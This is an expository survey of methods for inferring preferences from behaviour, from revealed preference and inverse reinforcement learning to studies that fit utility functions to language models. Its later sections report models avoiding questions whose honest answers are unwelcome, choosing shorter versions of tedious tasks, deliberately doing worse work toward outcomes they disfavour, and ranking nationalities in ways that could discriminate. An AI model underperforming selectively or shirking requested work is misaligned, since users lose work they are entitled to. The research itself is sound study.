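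A failure is evidence against one stable utility function over the goods that the researcher recorded, but the person may still have had an objective. The first shopper may have misread a price, or needed apples for a pie in the first week and pears for a guest in the second. We could restore consistency by treating "apples in pie week" as a separate good, but the same move can make any choices consistent, as with Bales's fruit trader. The shopper may also take a high price as a sign of quality, which would explain why she bought more of the more expensive fruit both times. Repeating the two sets of prices would help separate these explanations. If she keeps buying mostly whichever fruit costs more, a misread price is no longer plausible. We could then tell her that all the fruit is of the same quality and see whether she changes what she buys.

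## Inferring a utility function from behaviour

When someone's purchases satisfy GARP, many utility functions usually fit them. To choose one, or to fit one to choices that aren't perfectly consistent, we have to assume something about how the person's values lead to her actions. Researchers call this assumed process a planner. A planner can be rational or irrational, and assuming the wrong one leads to mistakes about what the person wants.

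### From choice frequencies to utility differences

The oldest methods infer utility from how often someone picks each option. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option's value to a person varies from moment to moment around an average, and that she picks whichever option is worth more to her at the time. If two options have the same average, she picks each about half the time. The further apart the averages are, the more often she picks the option with the higher one, so an observer can estimate the difference in utility from the frequencies. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler rule for paired comparisons. They gave each option a positive strength and set the chance of choosing A over B equal to A's strength divided by the sum of A's and B's strengths.

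Economists call models of this kind random utility models. If an option's strength grows exponentially with its utility, the Bradley–Terry rule becomes the Boltzmann formula, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

P(a) = exp(U(a)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(U(b)/σ) over all available options b

Here U is the utility function and σ is the amount of noise in the person's choices. MacDermott and colleagues used the same formula for their mice, with β in place of 1/σ. A person who follows it is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she picks better options more often and makes costly errors less often than cheap ones. For any two options, it follows that

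ln(P(a)/P(b)) = (U(a) − U(b))/σ

so choice frequencies reveal differences in utility, measured in units of noise.

Several quite different accounts of how people choose lead to this formula. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust (2026) set out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the commuter always picks the best option, but she knows things that the observer doesn't, such as that she has a parcel to collect near the back road. In a common machine learning version, she gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' version because they find it unclear why anyone should care about variety. They also mention Matějka and McKay, who derived the formula by assuming that finding out about the options takes effort. The commuter takes the back road equally often in the first and third accounts, but in the first these trips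 aren't mistakes, while in the third they may result from not having checked the traffic.

### A habit that looks like a preference

Suppose the bypass has opened. It gets the commuter to work in 15 minutes, against an average of 24 by the motorway, and she has heard about it. Over the following year she still takes the motorway on 90% of mornings. The odds are nine to one, so according to the formula the motorway has the higher utility, by

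ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 noise units.

To convert this into minutes, the observer needs to see some of her other choices. Suppose that when she chooses between two roads that are new to her, and one is five minutes quicker, she takes the quicker one 73% of the time. The log of those odds is about 1, so five minutes are worth one noise unit to her, and the nine minutes she would save on the bypass are worth 1.8. Yet she prefers the motorway by 2.2 units, so the observer has to conclude that she likes something about it that is worth 2.2 + 1.8 = 4 units, or 20 minutes. A navigation system that served this preference would send her by the motorway whenever it was less than 20 minutes slower.

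A different planner fits the same record even if she has no liking for the motorway. Suppose that on 88% of mornings she takes the motorway out of habit, without comparing routes. On the other 12% she is Boltzmann-rational and cares only about travel time, so she takes the motorway on about 14% of those mornings. Overall, she takes it on 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.14, or about 90%, of mornings. Another year of weekday mornings wouldn't help the observer decide between these explanations, because both predict the same share.

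### Inverse reinforcement learning

A single choice of road is a very simple case. Most behaviour is a sequence of actions, each of which affects what the person can do next. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, extends the inference to these sequences. The observer starts with the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the person's policy, or rule for choosing actions. The observer then looks for a reward function under which that policy is optimal.

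A reward function, unlike a copied policy, can be used in situations where there is no behaviour to copy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its history gives little idea of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from what they bought and sold, then simulated other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. Google used inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps to infer what travellers value in a route, such as speed, safety, scenery and the absence of hills. It trained a model with 360 million adjustable numbers on 110 million trips, which improved route quality by 16–24%.

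The original problem has too many solutions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a maximum entropy version, which allows for errors by treating a course of action as more likely the higher its total reward. A zero reward then predicts that the commuter will take each road equally often, so taking one road 90% of the time is evidence against it.

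For sequences, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(Q(s, b)/σ) over all actions b available in s

where Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the expected value of everything that follows. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the person values what follows as if she will choose perfectly from then on. In the maximum entropy model, she also counts the bonuses she will get later for varied choices.

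Even if the observer has the right planner, the reward is still ambiguous. Before the bypass, the motorway took 20 minutes if it was clear and 60 if it was jammed, with a jam one day in ten. One possible reward function subtracts a point for every minute the commuter drives. Another subtracts 24 points when she turns onto the motorway and nothing after that. Both subtract 30 points for the back road, so she takes the motorway under either. If roadworks then raise the chance of a jam to one half, the expected loss on the motorway rises to 40 points under the first function, and she switches to the back road, while under the second it is still 24 and she stays on the motorway.

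The two functions differ by what specialists call potential shaping. We attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and define a new reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that says how much the person values the next step relative to this one. In the example γ is 1, and the potential is −20 on a clear motorway, −60 on a jammed one and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a potential of this kind.

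Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can resolve this ambiguity, and identify the rewards up to a constant, by watching the agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. For the commuter, that means watching her before and during the roadworks. But the result holds only if the observer assumes the right planner. If she stays on the motorway during the roadworks out of habit, an observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that the second reward function was correct and that she cares about the road itself.

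The observer also has to know what she believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that an agent's model of the world, like its reward, can only partly be inferred from its behaviour. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs by assuming a reward instead, but few people's aims are as clear as those of the professional tennis players Anderson and colleagues studied. The researchers assumed that a server cares only about winning the game, and worked out what he must believe about where to aim.

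### When the planner is unknown

An observer who knows neither the planner nor the reward has a much harder task. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) define a planner as a function p that takes any reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with someone's behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows. They assume, in the observer's favour, that he already knows her entire policy, including what she would do in situations that haven't come up.

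Suppose the commuter always takes the motorway from home to work but takes the quickest road everywhere else. At least five pairs are compatible with this policy.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows her actual policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
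| Drives to work out of habit, otherwise pursues the reward | Minus the minutes on the road |
| Drives to work out of habit, otherwise avoids the reward | Plus the minutes on the road |

The first reward is the trivial utility function again. The fourth pair is the one most people would give. The fifth describes someone who wants to spend as long as possible on the road and is almost as bad at it as possible. The third planner produces the same behaviour whatever its reward, so we could add pairs that combine it with any other reward.

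People usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the first three pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest pairs possible. The fifth needs only two more minus signs than the fourth, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the commuter likes or hates driving. Preferring simple utility functions doesn't help either, since the simplest one assigns zero to everything.

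They also suspect that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the first three, because it includes judgements about which actions are mistakes. For example, people will pay more or less for a product after seeing an irrelevant number. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this conjecture is wrong, the sensible pair is just as simple as the others, and the observer still has no reason to choose it.

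More data won't help, because every pair in the table predicts the same action in every situation. An observer with a finite record can reject the trivial utility function by testing it on new choices, but that doesn't work for the fifth pair, because it predicts that she will change her route whenever the fourth pair does. For much the same reason, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high on MacDermott and colleagues' measure as one that always finds it.

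An assistant that acts on the wrong reward could do a lot of harm. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward compatible with the person's behaviour. If it must choose one of two roads for the commuter and has no idea which she prefers, its safest option is to toss a coin, which gives her the wrong road half the time.

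### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People infer each other's preferences every day, and often agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and say we can't derive them from behaviour alone. The most basic is that people usually try to get what they want, which rules out the fifth pair. The theorem therefore applies to an observer who makes no normative assumptions, even one who prefers simple explanations. For other observers, the important questions are which assumptions to make and how accurate they have to be.

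Such assumptions could come from evolution. An animal that wanted food and safety but reliably avoided them would be unlikely to survive, so an evolutionary assumption would favour planners that did well, given limited brainpower, in the environments where our ancestors lived. Mindermann and Armstrong think this assumption would be extremely difficult to apply in practice, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Still, evolution may be a better guide to whether people pursue their goals at all than to what those goals are.

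Other researchers build particular mistakes into the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues allowed for biases such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the strength of a person's biases together with her preferences. This works if the list of biases is right, but the method will treat any bias missing from the list as a preference, as happened with the commuter's habit.

A planner can also be learned from data. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a promising attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent that makes systematic errors. This starting point stops the method from settling on an anti-rational planner, so it functions as a normative assumption.

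Combining several kinds of evidence can also help. Suppose the commuter sometimes drives to work from a friend's house, where she has the same choice of roads but doesn't pass her usual junction. She should still take the motorway about 90% of the time if she likes it, but only about 14% of the time if she has a habit tied to that junction. We could also ask her, and she might say she keeps forgetting about the bypass.

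These results would convince most people, but only because of further assumptions. Someone could insist that she enjoys the motorway only when she sets off from home. What she says is also behaviour, and we need to assume something about how it relates to what she wants. People can be wrong about their motives, as the students were when they overrated tiredness as a reason for drinking coffee. Even the devaluation test depends on such an assumption. Experimenters take a rat's refusal to eat the pellets as evidence that it no longer wants them, so they treat its continued pressing as a habit. They could instead have said that it still wants the pellets and has developed a strange habit of not eating them. The rat's behaviour doesn't rule this out, although there are good reasons why nobody says it.

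Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that the hard part of inferring what people want is modelling their mistakes. Even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any situation, he says, we wouldn't know how to work out what that person wants. We normally improve a model by making it predict better, but a model that predicted the commuter perfectly would predict her mistakes too, and a machine that used it to choose her route would take the motorway. To do better than she does, the machine has to know which of her choices were mistakes, and better predictions of her choices wouldn't give it that information.

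### How much a wrong planner matters

Any planner simple enough to write down will be wrong about people to some extent. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless when a method has unlimited data but assumes a different planner from the one the person uses. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

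| Assumed planner | When the inferred reward has the right optimal policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only if the planner is right | Not guaranteed even if the planner is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the person takes the best actions most often in every state | Only if the planner is right, or wrong just about the amount of noise |
| Maximum entropy | In some other cases, which they found hard to describe intuitively | Only if the planner is right, or wrong just about the weight on varied choices |

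It is much safer to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational than that they are perfectly rational. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will identify the best action even if the person's errors follow a different pattern, as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other single action.

The commuter with the 90% share doesn't meet this condition, because the bypass is better and she takes it only one morning in ten. Suppose instead that she took the motorway out of habit on 30% of mornings. She would then take it about 40% of the time overall, and the observer would correctly infer that she is better off on the bypass. But the log of the odds would be only 0.4, so he would value the bypass at two minutes of her time instead of nine. If a new toll on the bypass mattered as much to her as five minutes, he would wrongly advise her to take the motorway. In this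 example, habit makes the observer underestimate how much better the bypass is, but he is wrong about which road is better only when she drives out of habit on more than about 42% of mornings.

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the three planners tolerates a wrong discount factor or a mistake about what actions lead to. They were surprised by the result for discounting, since researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. To see how it can matter, suppose the commuter has to spend an hour registering before she can use the bypass, and will then save nine minutes a day. If each day matters to her 85% as much as the day before, all the future savings together are worth

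9 × 0.85 ÷ (1 − 0.85) = 51 minutes

which is less than the hour, so she doesn't register. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 will value the savings at 891 minutes. He will then have to infer that she strongly dislikes the bypass.

These results require the optimal policies or the ranking to match exactly, so a tiny discrepancy counts as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced this standard with a distance between reward functions, which is zero when both rank all policies in the same order. They again concluded that very mild errors in the planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show how large the errors usually are. Some of the worst cases may disappear if we know in advance that the reward is of a restricted kind, for example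 that it depends only on arrival time.

How much this matters also depends on what we use the inferred reward for. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitating someone from finding out what she wants. A map service that suggested the motorway to the commuter would match what she usually does, and she might be content with it. The reward would mislead only someone who wanted to know whether she would be better off on the bypass.

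### How people interpret one another

If people share assumptions about planners, we can study those assumptions. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether people allow for habits when they predict what others will do. In the first experiment, 264 adults watched a traveller on a map take the shortest available route between work and home, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the traveller would take it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. For comparison, the paper cites research on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people missed half of the shortcuts that later opened.

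The next two experiments concerned a commuter called Bob, who could now take a new shortcut instead of his usual way home. The researchers told 51 people that Bob might have formed a habit, and asked how likely he was to take the shortcut after different numbers of days commuting. They thought he was less likely to take it the longer he had been commuting, though their average estimate levelled off at around 50%. Another 33 people answered much the same question without any mention of habit, and the number of days made no significant difference to their answers.

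A task about door knobs gave a different result. A man in a new job learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average answer was 83 when the knobs in his home turned clockwise and 41 when they turned anticlockwise. In the second case, people thought he was slightly more likely to jam the door than not, even though he knew how to avoid it. In another version where his home knobs turned anticlockwise, the average was 33 if he was in a hurry and 64 if he hesitated first. Nobody had mentioned habits to these participants.

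Gershman and colleagues conclude that people use the idea of habit unprompted, at least in some situations. They suggest that people may see finding a route as planning and turning a door knob as routine. People may still underestimate how often others act from habit, but the experiments can't show this because the researchers didn't measure how often real commuters miss shortcuts.

In the door-knob task, people also separated what someone wants from how he acts. In one version, participants learned that the man had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office all day. When his knobs at home turned that way, 32 of 41 participants put the mistake down to habit, and only one thought he had wanted to trap her. An observer who assumed that the man planned rationally would have had to conclude that he wanted to trap her. The participants avoided this error because they knew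 about his past and made a reasonable guess about his aims.

### Asking a language model what someone wants

Language models are trained on a great deal of text in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they might supply these shared assumptions. Some systems now give a language model a description of a person's preferences, ask how much various options are worth to her, and fit a utility function to the answers. This differs from fitting one to the model's own choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether any single utility function fits the answers.

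They asked two kinds of question. The first was the most that the person would pay for something, such as a hotel room. The second was how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive to her as another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's answers to the first question are $300 for room A and $250 for room B, and that the rooms cost $200 and $180. Room A then leaves her $100 better off and room B $70, so B would have to become $30 cheaper to match A. If the model's answer to the second question is that B could cost $20 more and still match A, no utility function in dollars fits all its answers. An assistant would book room A if it relied on the first kind of question and room B if it relied on the second.

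Ford and colleagues put 300 questions about flights, flats and hotel rooms to each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, and asked each question 15 times to average out random variation. They used three descriptions of a person's preferences for each type of purchase, which made nine tests per model. Five of the models failed all nine, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed four. Qwen's answers may not have been more consistent, since for hotels they were further from the best-fitting function than any other model's. Its inconsistencies would be harder to detect if its answers varied more at random.

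The best-fitting utility function had a typical error of 2–6% of the price for flights and flats, and 19–45% for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2–12%. A single utility function may therefore be a tolerable approximation for flights and flats, though even there the wording of the question could change which of two similar offers an assistant chooses.

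The test assumes that what a person would pay for something doesn't depend on how much money she has left, which is less plausible for a flat than for a flight. It also involved no human participants, and people give inconsistent answers about what they would pay too, so the models may be no worse than the people they stand in for. We also can't tell from the disagreement which answer is closer to what the person wants. Ford and colleagues suggest putting the same questions to the people who wrote the descriptions. This would allow a direct comparison, but we would still have to decide what to do when someone's stated price for a room differs from what she pays.

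## Attributing utility functions to language models

The models in Ford and colleagues' tests answered on behalf of somebody else. Other researchers fit a utility function to the choices a language model makes for itself. When they write that a model prefers something, they usually mean only that the model tends to choose it.

Finding a utility function that fits a model's choices well doesn't show that the model is pursuing what it chooses. If it were, the same preferences should also affect its work when nobody offers it a choice, and its mistakes should tend in one direction instead of varying from one attempt to the next. So far there is much better evidence for consistent choices than for either of these effects.

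### Choosing tasks and then doing them

Much of this research builds on *Utility Engineering* by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025). They described two outcomes to a language model, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse, and asked which it preferred. They then used a version of Thurstone's model to estimate a utility for each outcome from many such answers. According to the summary in *AI Revealed Preferences* by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), the main result was that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

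These are stated preferences, since the models never receive the things they choose. Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked a shorter or longer version of the same task. In another, it picked which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora. In the third, it picked between two pieces of professional work from a benchmark called GDPval. The researchers stopped the professional work after 300 tokens (words or parts of words) to save money, but the models could not know this when they chose.

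The researchers measured coherence by looking for cycles among sets of three tasks. Three tasks give three pairwise choices, which can come out in eight ways. Two of the eight are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. On the Quora questions, models with higher scores on a general index of capability tended to produce fewer cycles (correlation −0.67).

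Part of this trend comes from models that favour an option because of its position. Because the researchers shuffle the order, a model that always picks the first task effectively chooses between tasks at random, so it too produces cycles a quarter of the time. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the remaining correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

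Wang and colleagues think the results for all 20 models are more representative, because circular choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable for judging whether a utility function over tasks fits the choices, but less helpful for deciding whether capable models have better-ordered values. A weak model that answers by position may have no ranking of the tasks at all, so part of the improvement could come from more capable models no longer answering by position.

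The preferences were similar across models. Nearly all models most often chose questions that the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of text models write when they can write anything, which is mostly contemplative. Requests to explain a concept or fix a problem ranked next, and requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked last. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer was likely to be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven.

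When the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, they picked the shorter one more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues think nobody trained this preference into the models, since companies want models that do tedious work.

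Another possible explanation is that the models' training rewarded correct answers. All three tedious tasks have answers that can be wrong, and a list of 160 temperatures offers twice as many chances of a mistake as a list of 80, so a model might pick the shorter list. Metaphors can't be marked wrong in the same way. One could test this explanation with a task that is tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out one word 80 times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that features they did not label could be driving the choices.

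It is also unclear how much it matters that the models had to do the work. Economists make people live with their choices because people care about the consequences and so have a reason to choose carefully. We don't know that a model loses anything by converting 160 temperatures instead of 80. The design does remove one source of error, though, because the choice is part of the behaviour we want to explain and not just a report about it.

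### Medical decisions

*Utility Engineering* asked about outcomes that were certain. When outcomes are uncertain, an observer also needs to know what the model believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models information about patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. They asked each model for the probability that the patient was ill, and separately asked it to diagnose illness, diagnose no illness or defer the decision.

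If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs of the three options are

- diagnosing illness: (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- diagnosing no illness: p × the cost of a missed illness
- deferring: a fixed cost.

Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. Diagnosing no illness then has the lowest expected penalty when the probability of illness is below 12.5%, diagnosing illness does when it is above 50%, and deferring does in between. An observer can infer the relative penalties that would explain a model's decisions from the probabilities at which those decisions change. Yamin and colleagues did this with the Boltzmann formula.

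They also asked the models directly what costs they would use, first in general and then for particular patients. The table gives the percentage of each model's decisions that matched the best decision under each set of costs.

| Model | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs it reported in general | Costs it reported for particular patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 28% |
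| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73% | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 60% |

Revealed preferences therefore described the models' actions better than stated ones, although for Llama the narrowest gap was less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues appear to have fitted and scored them on the same decisions. This advantage probably doesn't explain gaps of 30 points or more, since they fitted only two cost ratios.

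A more serious concern is that some models deferred in almost every case in some conditions. The rule "always defer" would also match those decisions very well, without weighing any costs. As with the shopper who puts half her money in each envelope, we would need situations where the rule and the utility function predict different decisions.

Yamin and colleagues also gave each model its own earlier estimate of the probability in the prompt. Its decisions then matched a set of fitted costs 85–100% of the time, but these costs differed from the earlier ones, with deferral now given a higher cost relative to mistakes. If a model had stable values that were separate from its beliefs, reminding it of a belief should not have changed those values.

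The same problem appeared when the researchers gave the models the true probabilities. They predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if its costs stayed the same and only its beliefs changed. These predictions were negatively correlated with the actual improvements (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers used costs fitted to the decisions made after the change, but this required having already seen those decisions. A utility function can therefore summarise a model's decisions under one prompt without predicting what it will do under another.

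When the prompt told a model which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved towards them, but often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5's fitted costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

### Choosing between investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested the conditions for a utility function more directly. They asked 12 models to choose between investments, each with an average return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. For the seven models with publicly available weights, they could read the scores the model gives to each possible answer before it produces one. These scores work like the utilities in the Boltzmann formula. For the other five, they had to estimate utilities from the models' answers, as they would with people.

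They then fitted a utility function of the form

U = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return, σ is the standard deviation and β says how strongly the model avoids risk. All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. To see what the difference means, suppose one investment returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. At the lower value of β their utilities are about 5.6 and 8.9, so the riskier investment wins. At the higher value they are about 4.5 and 0.5, so the safer one does. Someone who lets a model invest for her may get quite different portfolios from different companies' models.

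The choices met several of the conditions well. After correcting for the order of the options, every model got a perfect score for favouring an investment that was better on both return and risk. Cycles were rare, with 11 of the 12 models scoring at least 0.957 out of 1 for transitivity and Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring 0.857.

The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that nobody should want. Under the Boltzmann formula, a model that chooses A three times as often as B should still do so after a bad option C is added. The odds shifted for every model, with scores ranging from 0.122 to 0.920 on a scale where 1 means no shift. The models mostly kept the same ranking but changed how strongly they favoured one option over another, which matters most when two options are nearly tied.

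The order of the options had a large effect when the options were otherwise identical. Nine of the 12 models almost always picked the investment in a particular position, so they scored below 0.1 for treating two identical investments equally. This is harmless by itself because the investments are the same, but an observer who ignored it would misread a preference for the letter A as a preference about money.

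Buchanan and Foster required models to answer in a single token, without reasoning first, so their results describe quick reactions. The researchers also showed that developers can change these preferences. After further training towards a chosen value of β, a small Llama model made choices that closely matched that value.

### Whether preferred outcomes improve a model's work

A preference that a model shows whenever someone asks it to choose might not affect anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by attaching outcomes that models ranked high or low to ordinary writing tasks.

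They first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Three of the four kinds of outcome involved saving a number of people of some religion, people of some nationality or animals of some species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

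The trivial utility function would fail this test, but some of the accuracy may come from the counts of lives, because a model that always saved the most lives would be easy to predict. Average accuracy was still 92.1% for the policies, which came with no such counts.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models read the two pieces in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and judged which was better.

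If the models cared about these outcomes the way a person might, they should have done better work for the ones they ranked higher. Across 8,400 comparisons, the work for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

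This result could simply mean that the judges can't recognise good work or that the models can't improve it, so Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt, with the following results.

| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct plea for effort, against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
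| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made the text longer, a change that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Essays grew by about 17 words and incident reports by about 66, compared with 0.3 and 1.6 words when the model's preferred outcome was at stake. The models could therefore produce work that the judges liked better, but the preferred outcomes didn't lead them to.

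The researchers also checked whether the promised outcomes weren't attractive enough. The share of wins didn't increase with the gap in utility between the two outcomes, or with the utility of the promised outcome when the alternative was a competition with no stated outcome. Even promising to save 1,000 people didn't produce better work than having nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

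### Interpreting the null result

The experiment is good evidence against a large average effect of this kind of incentive on this kind of work. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the preferred outcome wins only 53.6% of the time, far less often than the plea for effort does. The experiment is weaker evidence against small effects, or against effects in a few combinations that cancel out in the average.

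The design resembles outcome devaluation in that the value of the result changes while the task stays the same. By that test, the models weren't writing to get the sponsor's money to a cause. They might still have been pursuing something else, such as a good essay or compliance with the prompt. The effect of the plea fits that explanation, since an instruction to work harder changes what the prompt asks for.

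The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. A person who would work hard to save 1,000 lives has no reason to work harder for an imaginary sponsor. If so, a model's failure to respond could come from its beliefs, as in Wei Dai's version of the blue-minimising robot.

The results for harmful outcomes provide a partial answer. Models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore all the consequences described in the prompt. But they could have responded this way without believing in the sponsor. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and poor work may be a milder form of the refusals that the researchers removed from the data. A convincing test would need to let the model observe the consequences, for example by having it win several rounds and see the money arrive.

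Another possible objection is that the lower-ranked outcomes were still good, so a model that ranks one nationality above another could have reason to work hard for both if lives are at stake either way. This would explain why the two pieces were equally good, but not why neither kind of outcome led to better writing than a competition with no stated stakes.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, even when they look misaligned. That seems right for the risk that a model secretly works harder for causes it favours. But a ranking of nationalities could do harm whenever someone asks a model to choose. A system that helps to allocate medical aid makes the same kind of comparison that the researchers used to infer the ranking, and it can discriminate without trying to bring anything about.

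Other behaviour may also follow preferences more closely than writing quality does. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals are themselves close to choices. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the newest and most capable models, so their result may not apply to those.

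### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Another way to look for an objective is to study a model's mistakes. A model that repeatedly makes the same mistake may be pursuing something other than what we asked for, but no single objective seems to explain mistakes that differ every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving models the same question many times and dividing their errors into a part that stayed the same across attempts and a part that varied.

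Suppose a model estimates how long a drive takes, and the correct answer is 30 minutes. Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. Together they account for the whole of the average squared error:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. Here are four invented models. Each of the first three splits its responses evenly between two answers.

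| Answers in minutes | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or 41 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 20 or 40 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 29 or 31 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Always 40 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The models in the first two rows are about equally inaccurate, but for different reasons. The first consistently overestimates the time by about ten minutes, while the second is right on average, though each of its answers is wrong. Averaging four separate answers would reduce the second model's error from 100 to 25, but the first model's only from 101 to 100.25.

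For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula based on the probabilities of the answers. For programming tasks, they compared which automatic tests the model's code passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025, on questions about science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

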